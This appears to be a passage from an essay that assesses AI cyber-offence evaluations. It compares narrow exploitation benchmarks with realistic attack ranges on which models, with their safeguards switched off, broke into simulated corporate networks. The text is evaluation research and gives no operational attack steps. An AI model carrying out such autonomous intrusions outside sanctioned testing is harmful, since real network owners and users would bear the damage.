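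*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from an AISI range that took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is strong evidence of a kind of discovery that templated challenges rarely require.

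*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of the result's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the outdated equipment that accumulates in real companies. Some of these differences probably made the attack easier, but the lack of outdated equipment may have made it harder.

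A mistake in Zero Energy's router settings let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This was less serious than the shortcut in Meta's programs because the models still had to defeat those services. But it shows that a range built by hand with expert review can also contain an unintended easier route, and a single range has no other instances to compare it with.

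A range is also a small sample of possible networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate on that network is probably high. If the rate were below about 78%, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. More runs would make this estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how the model would do on a company network with a different design.

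Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* doesn't fully agree with AISI's results. It reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI and Irregular may have had different standards for a hardened target. If so, "hardened", like the contest labels "easy" and "hard", can't serve as a level on a common scale.

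### Whether narrow and realistic tests agree

Neither Bhatt and colleagues nor Glazunov and Brand report a correlation between scores on generated challenges and success on realistic targets. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* contains both kinds of test, but its results are too limited to establish a correlation. Llama 3 405B did best on the small generated programs, yet in 85 simulated attacks on a Windows machine by Llama 3 models, every attempt to carry out an exploit failed. These results are compatible because even the best score on the small programs was not high, and the models had no sophisticated harness in either test.

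More recent models have results on both narrow challenges and ranges, although these comparisons cover narrow challenges in general, not generated ones specifically. The narrow scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are AISI's results on expert-level CTF tasks, as reported by gentic.news. Those for the other two models come from Irregular's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges.

| Model | Narrow challenges | Range | Successful runs |
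|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |

The two pairs of models took different tests, so their results can't be combined. Within each pair, the narrow scores are roughly consistent with the range results. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close on both, and GPT-6 Astra was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on both. But nobody could have predicted from Sol's 85% and Astra's 100% that Sol would always fail on Zero Energy and Astra would always succeed. Their scores were even closer on Irregular's other narrow challenges, at 94% and 100% on simulated network attacks and 51% and 52% on avoiding detection.

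A small difference on narrow tasks can become a large one in a long attack. A model that succeeds at 85% of steps would complete 20 independent steps in a row only 4% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% would do so 82% of the time. In a real attack, a failed step matters less because the attacker can often retry it or find another route. Real attacks may also require skills that narrow tasks don't test, such as combining what the attacker has learned from several systems. The published scores aren't enough to determine whether differences in per-step success or these untested skills matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol.

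To show a convincing correlation, researchers would need results from many models on both generated exploitation tests and ranges, with the same harness and budget. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on any two difficult tests are likely to rise together. Researchers would therefore also have to show that generated exploitation tests predict success on ranges better than an ordinary programming test does. They would learn more by comparing models released at about the same time than by comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one.

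Results on realistic tests also depend heavily on the harness. The consulting company Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and treats the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy as one system. AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on its Zero Energy results. More realistic targets therefore don't solve the problem that Naptime exposed in 2024 with small generated programs.

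### Why narrow tests are still useful

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater's company had dismissed public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025, after its agents beat all of them within four weeks. This is a good reason not to use the benchmarks to rank the best models, but a weaker reason to abandon them for smaller models, which may still fail many of the tasks, or for questions other than which model is best.

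Small tests make controlled experiments affordable. Glazunov and Brand could change the prompt, crash detection, harness and number of attempts, repair the generator, and run the tests again. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Repeating all of Glazunov and Brand's comparisons on such a range would be expensive and would still measure performance on only one network.

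Narrow tests also make it easier to find out why a model fails. A model that fails on a range may have missed the first weakness, chosen a poor route or been unable to build an exploit. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, and Meta's tests do this for exploitation. They can show, for example, that a model can satisfy a program's conditions but can't work out how its memory is arranged. Even together, these results don't measure hacking ability, but they can help explain a model's score on a broader test.

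Automatic scoring is another advantage. Glazunov and Brand praised Meta's tests because the model had to produce an input and the program either crashed or didn't. A plausible but wrong answer is less likely to pass this check than to convince another model grading a written explanation. The faulty helper function shows that a test can count the wrong result even when that result is unambiguous, but other researchers can rerun the program and find the mistake.

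A narrow test is also easier to renew than a whole network. OpenAI renewed ExploitBench without templates by rebuilding it with newer flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the new version, which leaves room to measure improvement that the original no longer had.

A low score on an easy generated test can be informative too, because a model that can't exploit a flaw in a 100-line program, even with good tools, clear instructions and many attempts, is unlikely to exploit similar flaws in software with millions of lines. Meta's first results don't support this conclusion because the models had no tools and little information. A high score is weaker evidence about real software, because the model has found and exploited flaws only in programs that the designer guaranteed had one.
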